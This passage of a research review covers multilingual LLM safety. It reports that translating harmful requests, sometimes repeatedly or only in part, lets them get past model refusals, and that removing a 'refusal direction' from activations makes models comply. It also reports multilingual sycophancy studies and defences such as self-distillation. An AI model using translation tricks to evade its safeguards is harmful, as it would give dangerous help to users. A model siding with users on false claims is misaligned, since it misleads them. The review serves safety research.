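Migone could not rank the ten models reliably. Nine of them changed rank depending on which of three methods was used to condition on English safety, although the models' answers stayed the same. For example, suppose model A answers 90 of 100 English requests safely and fails on 27 of those after translation, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B answers only 60 safely and fails on 15 of those, a rate of 25%. B looks better, but its 60 are probably the requests that are easiest to refuse. Now suppose both models answered the same 55 requests safely in English, and after translation A fails on 11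 of them and B on 14. On these shared requests, the rates are 20% for A and 25% for B, so A looks better.

### Garbled translations and misread requests

Migone also found that bypass rates were highest in certain language families, and that most models shared this pattern. But the pattern overlaps with garbled translation, which may partly explain it. The differences between models are more reliable, because they remained after every control Migone applied, and bad translation alone cannot explain why one model handles it better than another.

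Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) show in *Minionese* how much translation alone can change the unsafe rate. They sent 385 harmful requests from AdvBench to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. In one version they translated each request once, and in another they translated it into the target language, back into English and into the target language again. The extra translation raised the unsafe rate from 15% to 48% for Llama 3.1-8B in Hindi, and from 14% to 51% for Aya Expanse 8B in Korean.

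They also rewrote the requests in a different script, or translated only the harmful words and left the rest in English. Across the four versions, Llama refused most requests in 75% of the language and version combinations for Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese, but in 31% for Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. The other two models showed a similar drop between the two groups.

Ifebi and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe unless a classifier labeled it a refusal, so these unsafe rates include answers that misread the request or merely translated it. They first removed answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but this would not remove a fluent answer to the wrong question. Llama's rate on plain translations averaged about 8% in five high-resource languages and reached 97% in isiZulu and 100% in Yoruba. Counting everything except refusals as unsafe would have raised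 GPT-4's 2023 rate in Hmong from 28.9% to 95.4%.

To find out whether the models had detected that the requests were harmful, Ifebi and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and trained a simple classifier to use the activations to distinguish the two. The classifier did well in Swahili and Hindi, even in conditions where the models often complied, but in isiZulu and Yoruba its accuracy approached chance in the models' later layers. This suggests that the models detected the harm in Swahili without refusing, but largely failed to detect it in isiZulu. The evidence is indirect, because a classifier can pick up differences that the model does not use.

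Poor understanding of a language can lower a model's measured rate of unsafe answers as well as raise it. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that answers in low-resource languages were more often harmful and less often relevant. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B refused elaborate role-play attacks 27.8 percentage points more often in Bengali than in English. Answers that did not refuse were also less harmful outside English, averaging 51 on a 100-point scale compared with 73 in English. The paper attributes this to weaker command of long instructions, not to greater caution. It also limited answers to 768 tokens, which cut off more answers outside English because text in other scripts needs more tokens. This made those answers look less harmful.

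*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) recommends publishing a comprehension rate next to every unsafe rate. It tested models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests and resisted them in all three languages.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

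Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to divide an unsafe rate into its causes. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same set of results. Here the model is the pupil, the harmful request is the question, and a safe answer is a correct one. The probability that model $j$ answers request $i$ safely in language $L$ is:

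$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$, which also appears in the loss for reward models, turns any number into a probability. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safe the model is in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer or less safe this model is in language $L$ |
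| $\beta_i$ | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | The extra difficulty of the language, for all models and requests |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose a model has $\theta = 0.9$ and a request has $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition, so the probability of a safe answer is $\sigma(1.8)$, or 86%. If $\delta$ is −0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.3 in Swahili, the bracket shrinks to 0.3 and the probability falls to $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%. If this request is also unusually hard in Swahili, with $\tau = 0.5$, the bracket becomes −0.2 and the probability falls to 40%. The unsafe rate therefore rises from 14% to 60%, and the formula shows how much of the rise comes from each source.

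The data alone cannot determine this division. If $\gamma$ for Swahili goes up by 0.1 and every Swahili $\tau$ goes down by 0.1, the formula gives the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that $\tau$ is near zero for most requests, and especially for 40 anchors, requests that seemed about equally hard in every language. In their simulations, this way of choosing anchors worked well when as many requests became easier in another language as became harder. When half of all requests became harder and none easier, it did worse than choosing anchors at random. They estimated the real split at 59% harder and 41% easier. When they replaced English as the reference language, the ranking of models changed little, but many of the 100 requests with the highest $\tau$ were different.

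Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to 1.9 million answers, covering ten attempts by each of 61 model configurations at every MultiJail request in ten languages. The configurations came from 16 models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each run at up to four randomness settings. Most are smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. To test the formula, they left out one language at a time and predicted its results. The formula gave a safe result a higher score than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, while predictions from past rates in each language were no better than chance. But when they left out a whole family of models, looking up how other models had done on each request in each language worked slightly better than the formula.

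Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's. The finding therefore rests on about six models. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for differences between languages. OpenAI's models showed the more familiar pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

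Zhang and colleagues do not know why some models do worse in English. The requests come from English speakers and may work best in their original wording. They doubt this explanation, partly because 22 of 53 configurations were also least safe in English on XSafety, another set of requests. But XSafety also relies on translation. Eight more OpenAI configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations were least safe in English on XSafety than on the first set, so the effect depends partly on the requests.

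Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok gives less harmful help in the other languages simply because it often fails to understand them. They had GPT-4.1-mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers, and it found them in 2.2% of the answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Excluding these answers changed each unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, and the English rate stayed at least six points above the others. The check probably missed some misunderstandings, because it counted any refusal, and any answer that engaged with the content, as genuine. Nawal and colleagues used finer categories, with separate labels for garbled text and for excuses about the language of a web page.

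Some errors came from the requests themselves. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues later asked other native speakers to rate 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and these raters found noticeable problems in 11%. For example, a request about hot-wiring a car became a request about warming it up in Bengali. The judge marked only 43% of the models' answers to it as safe, so either the models guessed the original meaning or the judge marked harmless advice as harmful. Such cases were rare, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Native speakers also examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of $\tau$ and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

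The choice of judge can affect the measured unsafe rate as much as the language does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

### What refusal tests miss

Over-refusal is hard to see in many safety tests because a model that refused everything would have a bypass rate of zero and be rated as perfect. One MultiJail request asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online, and a model that refuses to help is scored as safe. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests in MultiJail as harmless or mostly harmless. The format of a request can also increase refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of 12 Indian languages in which requests in JSON, a data format, led to more refusals without preventing jailbreaks. AfriGuard, by Azime and colleagues, tests whether models refuse safe requests and whether they comply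 with unsafe ones, and its reviewers checked that the reference answers make neither error.

Translated tests also miss harms that have no English equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from an industry body, describes an exercise in Singapore in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in regional languages and found over 1,000. The brief deals mainly with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the danger of an answer can also depend on the place. For example, advice about biological materials may matter much more where the law does not control access to them.

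Rewriting requests for a local setting is one remedy, but the results can be hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models treated culturally familiar requests in Twi, a language of Ghana, more leniently than requests from a standard English test set. The models' answers to both were unstable, so the difference may not be due to safety alone. Separate safety filters have a related weakness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one such filter covers 119 languages, but that the multilingual data behind these tools was largely machine-translated from English examples.

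Models can also do harm by agreeing with a false or dangerous statement, which refusal tests do not measure. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied this tendency to side with the user in six open models and 38 languages. For each prompt, they prepared two fixed replies, one endorsing the user's view and one disagreeing or declining, and compared the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each. They counted the model as sycophantic if the endorsing reply scored higher, even if the model would never have written either reply. The table gives the rates as percentages. The last column covers five languages almost absent from instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

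| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Sarvam-M's developers trained it for Indian languages, which make up part of the low-resource group, and its rate there was no higher than in high-resource languages. Its rate in the last group was almost three times as high. Shah and colleagues conclude that training data matters more than model size.

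A model that could not tell the two replies apart would choose the endorsing one about half the time, so rates near 50% may reflect poor comprehension rather than a tendency to agree with the user. Guessing would also explain why the rise was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones (28.8 and 29.0 points for Mistral). It does not explain why several models chose the endorsing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but those rates may arise because the endorsing replies use more common words. Scoring the same replies without the prompt would help rule this out.

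### How few languages the tests cover

Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Migone's 79 languages are about 1% of the total. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) cites a review of public safety datasets in which every dataset included English and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

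The Frontier Model Forum proposes full testing in a set of priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. It suggests testing for jailbreaks in more languages, since an attacker can use any language. It also advises developers to report results separately for each language and type of harm, and to check AI judges in every language before relying on them. In a joint test by several governments in ten languages, AI judges differed most from human experts in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of text, so the check is needed even in high-resource languages.

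The brief warns against relying only on machine-translated English tests, but machine translation makes testing dozens of languages affordable. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that machine translation is generally worse in languages with less web text. Translated safety tests are therefore generally less reliable in those languages.

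## Safety training in English and its effect in other languages

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so tests on those models cannot isolate the effect of English safety training. Researchers instead train an open model on English data alone and test it in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that this training greatly reduced toxic text across 17 languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that alignment training helped much less with harmful requests in low-resource languages, even when the training data was translated into those languages.

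### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li and colleagues worked with models that continue a text, so they trained them to avoid toxic wording rather than to refuse requests. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English preference pairs from earlier research, using no examples in any other language. Each pair contained two continuations of the same opening words, with the non-toxic one marked as preferred over the toxic one.

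The test used about 1,000 prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Professionals translated some of these from English, and other writers composed some directly in the language being tested. Each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The first column gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored over 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a lower number means more fluent writing. The last column measures diversity as the proportion of word pairs in the continuations that are distinct. All figures are averages over the 17 languages, before and after training.

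| Model | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 → 3.9 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 → 6.3 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 → 14.5 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 → 21.4 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 → 20.1 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 → 23.2 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

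The toxicity column reflects the worst of 25 attempts, so it overstates how toxic a typical continuation was. mGPT's continuations had an average toxicity score of only 0.12 before training and 0.03 after. The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained only small components added to them, which made up less than 2% of the parameters. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B both ways, the version with added components stayed more toxic.

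Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%. Some of that increase may not be a loss of fluency, because about 40% of the prompts already contain toxic words, and a clean continuation of such a prompt is less predictable than a toxic one. Diversity held steady in the BLOOM models and fell most in Aya-23. Li and colleagues checked general ability only in BLOOM 7.1B, where scores on three standard tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than one point.

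A model can get a low toxicity score without objecting to the prompt. For example, one Spanish prompt is a threat to kill gay people. Before training, mGPT continued it with an insult. After training, it treated the threat as a quotation in a news story and added that the president had confirmed the young people's deaths.

None of the 17 languages is low-resource, because Li and colleagues could use only languages that Perspective API can score. mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

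### Neurons that respond to several languages

Li and colleagues explained the transfer by looking inside mGPT. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Part of each layer consists of neurons, and together they add this to the vector:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = g(k_j \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input vector to this part of the layer. Each neuron $j$ has a vector $k_j$ that detects a pattern and a vector $v_j$ that it adds to the result when that pattern is present. The neuron's activation, $a_j$, is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_j$. The function $g$ keeps large positive values and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. mGPT has 196,608 such neurons.

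The researchers first looked for the neurons that produce toxic text. They trained a simple classifier on the model's final vectors to separate toxic from non-toxic English comments, which gave them a direction corresponding to toxicity. Of the 100 neurons whose $v_j$ were closest to that direction, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

Li and colleagues then checked which words each of the 36 neurons makes more likely. One neuron promotes words related to propaganda and corruption in English, German and Russian, and others promote sexual words in many languages. However, they could assign no toxic theme to at least 12 of the 36. They had picked the neurons using English prompts, but the neurons were also active on toxic prompts in many of the other languages.

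To test whether the neurons cause toxic text, the researchers manually lowered all 36 activations, and average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising just four of them turned the neutral opening "I want to" into obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. They also found that the activations were lower in every language after DPO training in English.

According to this explanation, a single neuron detects toxic context and promotes toxic words in several languages, so training that makes it less active in English also makes it less active in the other languages.

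Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity across four models. They took models without DPO training and gave only the 256 most toxic neurons the activations they would have after it. In Llama 3.1-8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas full DPO training lowered it to 0.241. Most of the remaining reduction came from small changes spread over all the neurons.

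Li and colleagues reduced the activations of the 36 neurons by an amount they chose, which shows that these neurons can control toxicity in many languages. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much DPO relies on such neurons, though only in English and not in mGPT. If their result holds for mGPT, suppressing the 36 neurons would not fully explain the transfer. Changes spread over many neurons could still carry over to other languages, provided the model represents toxicity similarly in each.

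### Why sentence matching predicts transfer

If the explanation depends on shared representations, transfer should be strongest where the model represents a sentence and its English translation alike. A little algebra shows why. In plain gradient descent, a training step on an English text with vector $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ changes the neuron's $k_j$ by some multiple of that vector, say $-c\,x_{\mathrm{en}}$. For a text in another language with vector $x_L$, the neuron's input $k_j \cdot x_L$ then changes by

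$$-c\,(x_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot x_L)$$

Suppose all the vectors have length one. If the Spanish vector has a similarity of 0.9 to the English one, the neuron's input falls 90% as much in Spanish as in English. If the Korean vector has a similarity of 0.2 to the English one, the input falls only 20% as much in Korean.

Li and colleagues measured this similarity with a sentence-matching test. They computed vectors for 200 toxic prompts in English and their translations in another language. For each translated prompt, they checked whether the most similar English vector belonged to the matching prompt. They averaged the accuracy over mGPT's layers and compared it with the percentage fall in toxicity after English training. The correlation across languages was 0.73 for mGPT and ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 for three other models.

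A developer could run this test before any training, using only a few hundred translated sentences. But a correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and the languages that match well have other advantages. Spanish, German and their close relatives share vocabulary and an alphabet with English. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, where toxicity fell least, had the least text of the 17 in mGPT's pretraining data. The study cannot separate the effect of similar representations from that of more text. It suggests that transfer to isiZulu would be weak, but did not measure it.

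### Training on Hausa, Igbo and Urdu

*The Language Barrier* trained Llama 2 7B on human preference data machine-translated into low-resource languages, first with SFT and then with a reward model and reinforcement learning. It tested the resulting models on harmful requests in five high-resource languages, including English and Chinese, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. It also tested Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already aligned. GPT-4 labelled the answers.

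The harmful columns in the table show the percentage of relevant answers (those that were neither nonsensical nor missed the point) that were harmful. The relevant columns show how many answers remained after the others were excluded.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
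| After SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid much of the gain. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

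After SFT, fewer than three in ten answers in the low-resource languages were relevant. Multiplying the averages suggests that the model then produced roughly 20 harmful answers per 100 requests in the low-resource languages and 22 in the high-resource ones. By the same estimate, SFT raised refusals from about 7 to 16 per 100 requests in the high-resource languages, but only from about 5 to 8 in the low-resource ones.

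The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning in one language at a time. Training on a high-resource language, such as English, helped only in high-resource languages. Training on a low-resource language did not help in either group.

They concluded that the gap came from pretraining, in which the model had seen too little Hausa or Igbo to learn from the alignment examples. Before alignment, the harmful rates of the two groups had differed by only three points, and the alignment data was balanced across languages. To test this explanation, they repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than before in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. More multilingual text helped slightly, but the experiment doesn't show that a lack of it caused the gap.

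Poor translation could also explain much of the result. A fairly small translation model produced both the training examples and the test requests. Even if every language had the same number of examples, those in a low-resource language such as Kamba were probably translated less well, and a model cannot learn much from garbled demonstrations, however good its pretraining.

### Whether task, language or model explains the difference

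The two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest.

| | High- and mid-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text without toxic words | Large improvement | Not tested |
| Refusing harmful requests | Clear improvement | Little improvement |

The model is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because both studies used Llama 2 7B. Training on Li and colleagues' English pairs reduced the model's rate of toxic continuations from 55.5% to 21.4%. But the two studies used different training methods, and neither tested the other's method.

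The choice of languages is a more likely explanation for the difference. Both studies found improvements in Spanish, French, Portuguese and Chinese, and the weak results in *The Language Barrier* all come from languages that Li and colleagues did not test. Li and colleagues' own results also support this explanation, since transfer was weaker in the languages with the least pretraining text.

Transfer probably also depends on the task. To avoid toxic text, a model mainly has to make certain words less likely, which it can do without understanding the whole passage, whereas to refuse a request it has to work out what the user wants, recognise the harm and switch to a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues also think transfer depends on the task, citing evidence that refusals carry over poorly even to Chinese, but that training with English reward models does carry over for summarising.

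Refusals can carry over better in newer models. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training in only high-resource languages left Gemma 2 9B with an attack success rate of 1.16% on a multilingual version of AdvBench. Qwen3-8B's rate was 5.88% on that test and 23.39% on MultiJail. The study's own method, which adds data in lower-resource languages to stabilize the transfer, achieved lower rates with both models on both tests. The developers of both models had already given them some safety training, so the low rates are not due to the new training alone.

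Testing toxic continuations in Hausa or Igbo would fill the empty cell in the table. This test would need a toxicity scorer that works in those languages.

### One refusal direction in 14 languages

A related dispute concerns refusals inside the model. Earlier research on English had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Researchers find this direction by averaging the model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones:

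$$r = \mu_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}$$

Removing the direction from the model's activations as it runs makes the model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction found in one language works in others. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages and used 128 of each kind to compute a direction. They then removed that direction while the model answered 572 other harmful prompts in every language.

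Removing the English direction made several models comply with most harmful requests in all 14 languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked almost as well, usually raising compliance to about 90% or more. Adding the English direction lowered compliance, which fell to zero for Gemma 2 9B in most of the languages.

Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language, was an exception. Before any intervention, the three models that the study compared most closely complied with between 57% and 83% of Yoruba requests. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut its compliance rate from 58% to 28%, but did not bring it near zero.

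Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why translated attacks still succeed if languages share a refusal direction. In English, the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two clearly separate groups. In other languages the groups are closer together, and the harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse fall between them. A harmful prompt in such a language moves the model only part of the way towards refusing. Their measurements of separation don't fit this explanation perfectly, because two of the three models separated the prompts better in Yoruba than in German but were far safer in German.

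Other work has found shared neurons for refusal as well as shared directions. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified the neurons that matter for refusals in each language, then picked out those the language shares with English.

### A weak signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) rejects the idea of a universal direction. It introduces LoDNA, a dataset of harmful prompts in four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English set, then wrote a second version of each prompt in phrasing more natural to their community.

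The researchers computed the direction $r$ separately for English and for each African language, and measured how much of the English direction the other one contains:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}} \times 100$$

A value of 100 means that harmful prompts in language $L$ move the model along the English refusal direction as far as English ones do. Zero means they don't move it along that direction, and a negative value means they move it the opposite way. The table shows the results for the corrected translations, as percentages.

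| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%, and native speakers also noticed that Llama refused more reliably in Swahili than in the other three languages. Results for the localised prompts were within about three points of those for the translated prompts.

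A weakness in the design could by itself produce low values. The harmful prompts were translations of one English set, but the harmless ones came from a different source in each language: a collection of safety prompts for English, a set of translated sentences for Twi and the *Aya Dataset* for Hausa. Subtracting the two averages therefore captures differences in topic and style as well as in harm. If those differences vary between languages, the directions will diverge even in a model that treats harm identically in all of them. The same problem may explain why the directions for translated and localised prompts were nearly identical, with similarities of 0.95 or more, since both calculations subtract the same harmless average.

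The researchers used the same Swahili prompts in all three models and found a strong signal in only one, so the prompts alone cannot explain everything. On average, the models had about a 1% probability of beginning an answer with a standard refusal. That figure does not count refusals in unexpected words or in the wrong language, and it may also be low because the models often produced broken text.

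The paper argues that the models understand the requests but do not connect them to refusal. Its main example is a Swahili answer from Mistral that offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. But the native speakers noted that this answer showed only a limited understanding of the request.

### How both findings can be right

The two studies measure different properties of the same direction. Wang and colleagues changed the model's activations directly and observed its behavior, whereas *The Illusion* measured how far ordinary prompts alone move those activations.

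Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations reach 5 along the refusal direction. Harmless prompts score 0 in every language, harmful English prompts score 10, and harmful Twi prompts score 0.6, so the retained share is 6%. The model refuses harmful prompts in English but complies with them in Twi. Adding 10 along the direction makes it refuse in both languages. The direction therefore controls refusal in Twi, although harmful Twi prompts hardly activate it.

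Before computing the direction for each language, Wang and colleagues also discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. They were therefore comparing only cases in which refusal worked, while *The Illusion* averaged over all the harmful prompts. This difference makes agreement between languages more likely in Wang and colleagues' study.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the interventions in October with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen 2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

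| Language of the request | No change | English direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 5.9 | 33.2 | not reported |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 43.9 | 71.9 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 72.2 | 88.6 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 84.6 | 92.0 | 43 |

Adding the English direction more than halved the failures in Bashkir and Tajik, so it can induce refusals even in languages where the model almost never refuses without it. This fits with a shared direction that prompts in those languages barely activate. However, the model still failed to refuse more than 40% of the requests. These percentages count every answer that is not a refusal, including any that misread the request.

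The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English requests. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusals in any language. Her Tajik figures support this less clearly, because removing the Tajik direction raised failures from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. A direction computed from a language with few refusals may contain part of the shared direction, mixed with noise.

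She also found that the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one in the layer where she intervened, but resembled it more in later layers. *The Illusion* took its main measurements in layer 16 of every model, so it may have missed signals in other layers.

The two studies' broader claims still conflict. Wang and colleagues write that the shared direction appears not to depend on a language's resource level, but Yoruba was weak evidence for that, and they accept that the result may not extend to languages with extremely little text. *The Illusion* overstates its case when it treats its results as strong evidence against universality, since it never tested whether the English direction controls refusals in its four languages. Removing and adding that direction in Twi or Hausa, with matching harmless prompts, would test this directly.

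Recognising harm may also be a separate step from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in every layer of Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, the direction for detecting harm was unrelated to the direction for refusing. A model could therefore fail in Twi because it does not detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still does not refuse. Ifebi and colleagues' results suggest that both happen, with failure to detect harm more likely in isiZulu and Yoruba, and failure to refuse after detecting it more likely in Swahili.

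The answer may also differ between models. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke activations down into many small features and compared the safety-related ones with those that identify a prompt's language. The two kinds of feature overlapped in the later layers of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B but stayed largely separate in Gemma 2 9B. Altering the safety features could also make a model write less fluently or switch to another language. All eight languages in the study have far more text than Twi. *The Illusion* did not include Gemma, so it is unclear whether its results would hold for that model.

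## Copying a model's English refusals into Javanese

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD) in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. MSD trains a model to treat a harmful request in Javanese as it would if it could also see the English version. The method needs harmful questions translated into several languages, but no example answers in any language, because the model produces the answers itself.

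*Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SDRRL, an earlier method that also used a model's stronger languages to improve its weaker ones. But SDRRL relies on translating the model's English answers into each target language, which costs money and introduces errors.

### One model as teacher and student

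Distillation usually means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. In MSD, the teacher and the student start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. The student's prompt contains only the Javanese question, and the teacher's adds the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese.

For each question, one of the two writes an answer. At every position in that answer, both compute a probability for each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising this loss:

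$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \tilde{w}_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^{*}, C, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the Javanese question, $x^{*}$ is its English version, $C$ is the instruction and $y$ is the answer. The student's probabilities are $p_S$ and the teacher's are $p_T$. The weight $\tilde{w}_t$ sets how much each token counts.

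Suppose the first word of an answer can be either an apology or the start of a recipe for a bomb. The teacher gives the apology a probability of 90%, and the student gives it 10%. The KL divergence at this position is 1.76. If training raises the student's probability for the apology to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer. If it begins to comply with a harmful request, it can learn from the teacher's probabilities how to stop and refuse from that point. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer, so the student mostly trains on good answers but gets less practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

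The teacher's parameters stay fixed during training. In one experiment, Qin and colleagues instead moved them gradually toward the student's. At the fastest update rate, Qwen3-8B failed on 35% of harmful questions after training, compared with 22% before.

### Giving more weight to the refusal

Most words in a refusal have little to do with the decision to refuse. Qin and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

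$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\big(1 - p_S(y_t^{*})\big)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities over its 32 most likely tokens, which measures how uncertain the teacher is. $y_t^{*}$ is the teacher's most likely token, and $\tilde{w}_t$ is $w_t$ divided by its average over the answer.

In the example above, the teacher gives the apology a fairly high probability and the student gives it only 10%, so $w_t$ is 0.82. If, at a later position, the teacher splits its probability evenly among four equally good connecting words and the student gives the teacher's choice 25%, $w_t$ is 0.45.

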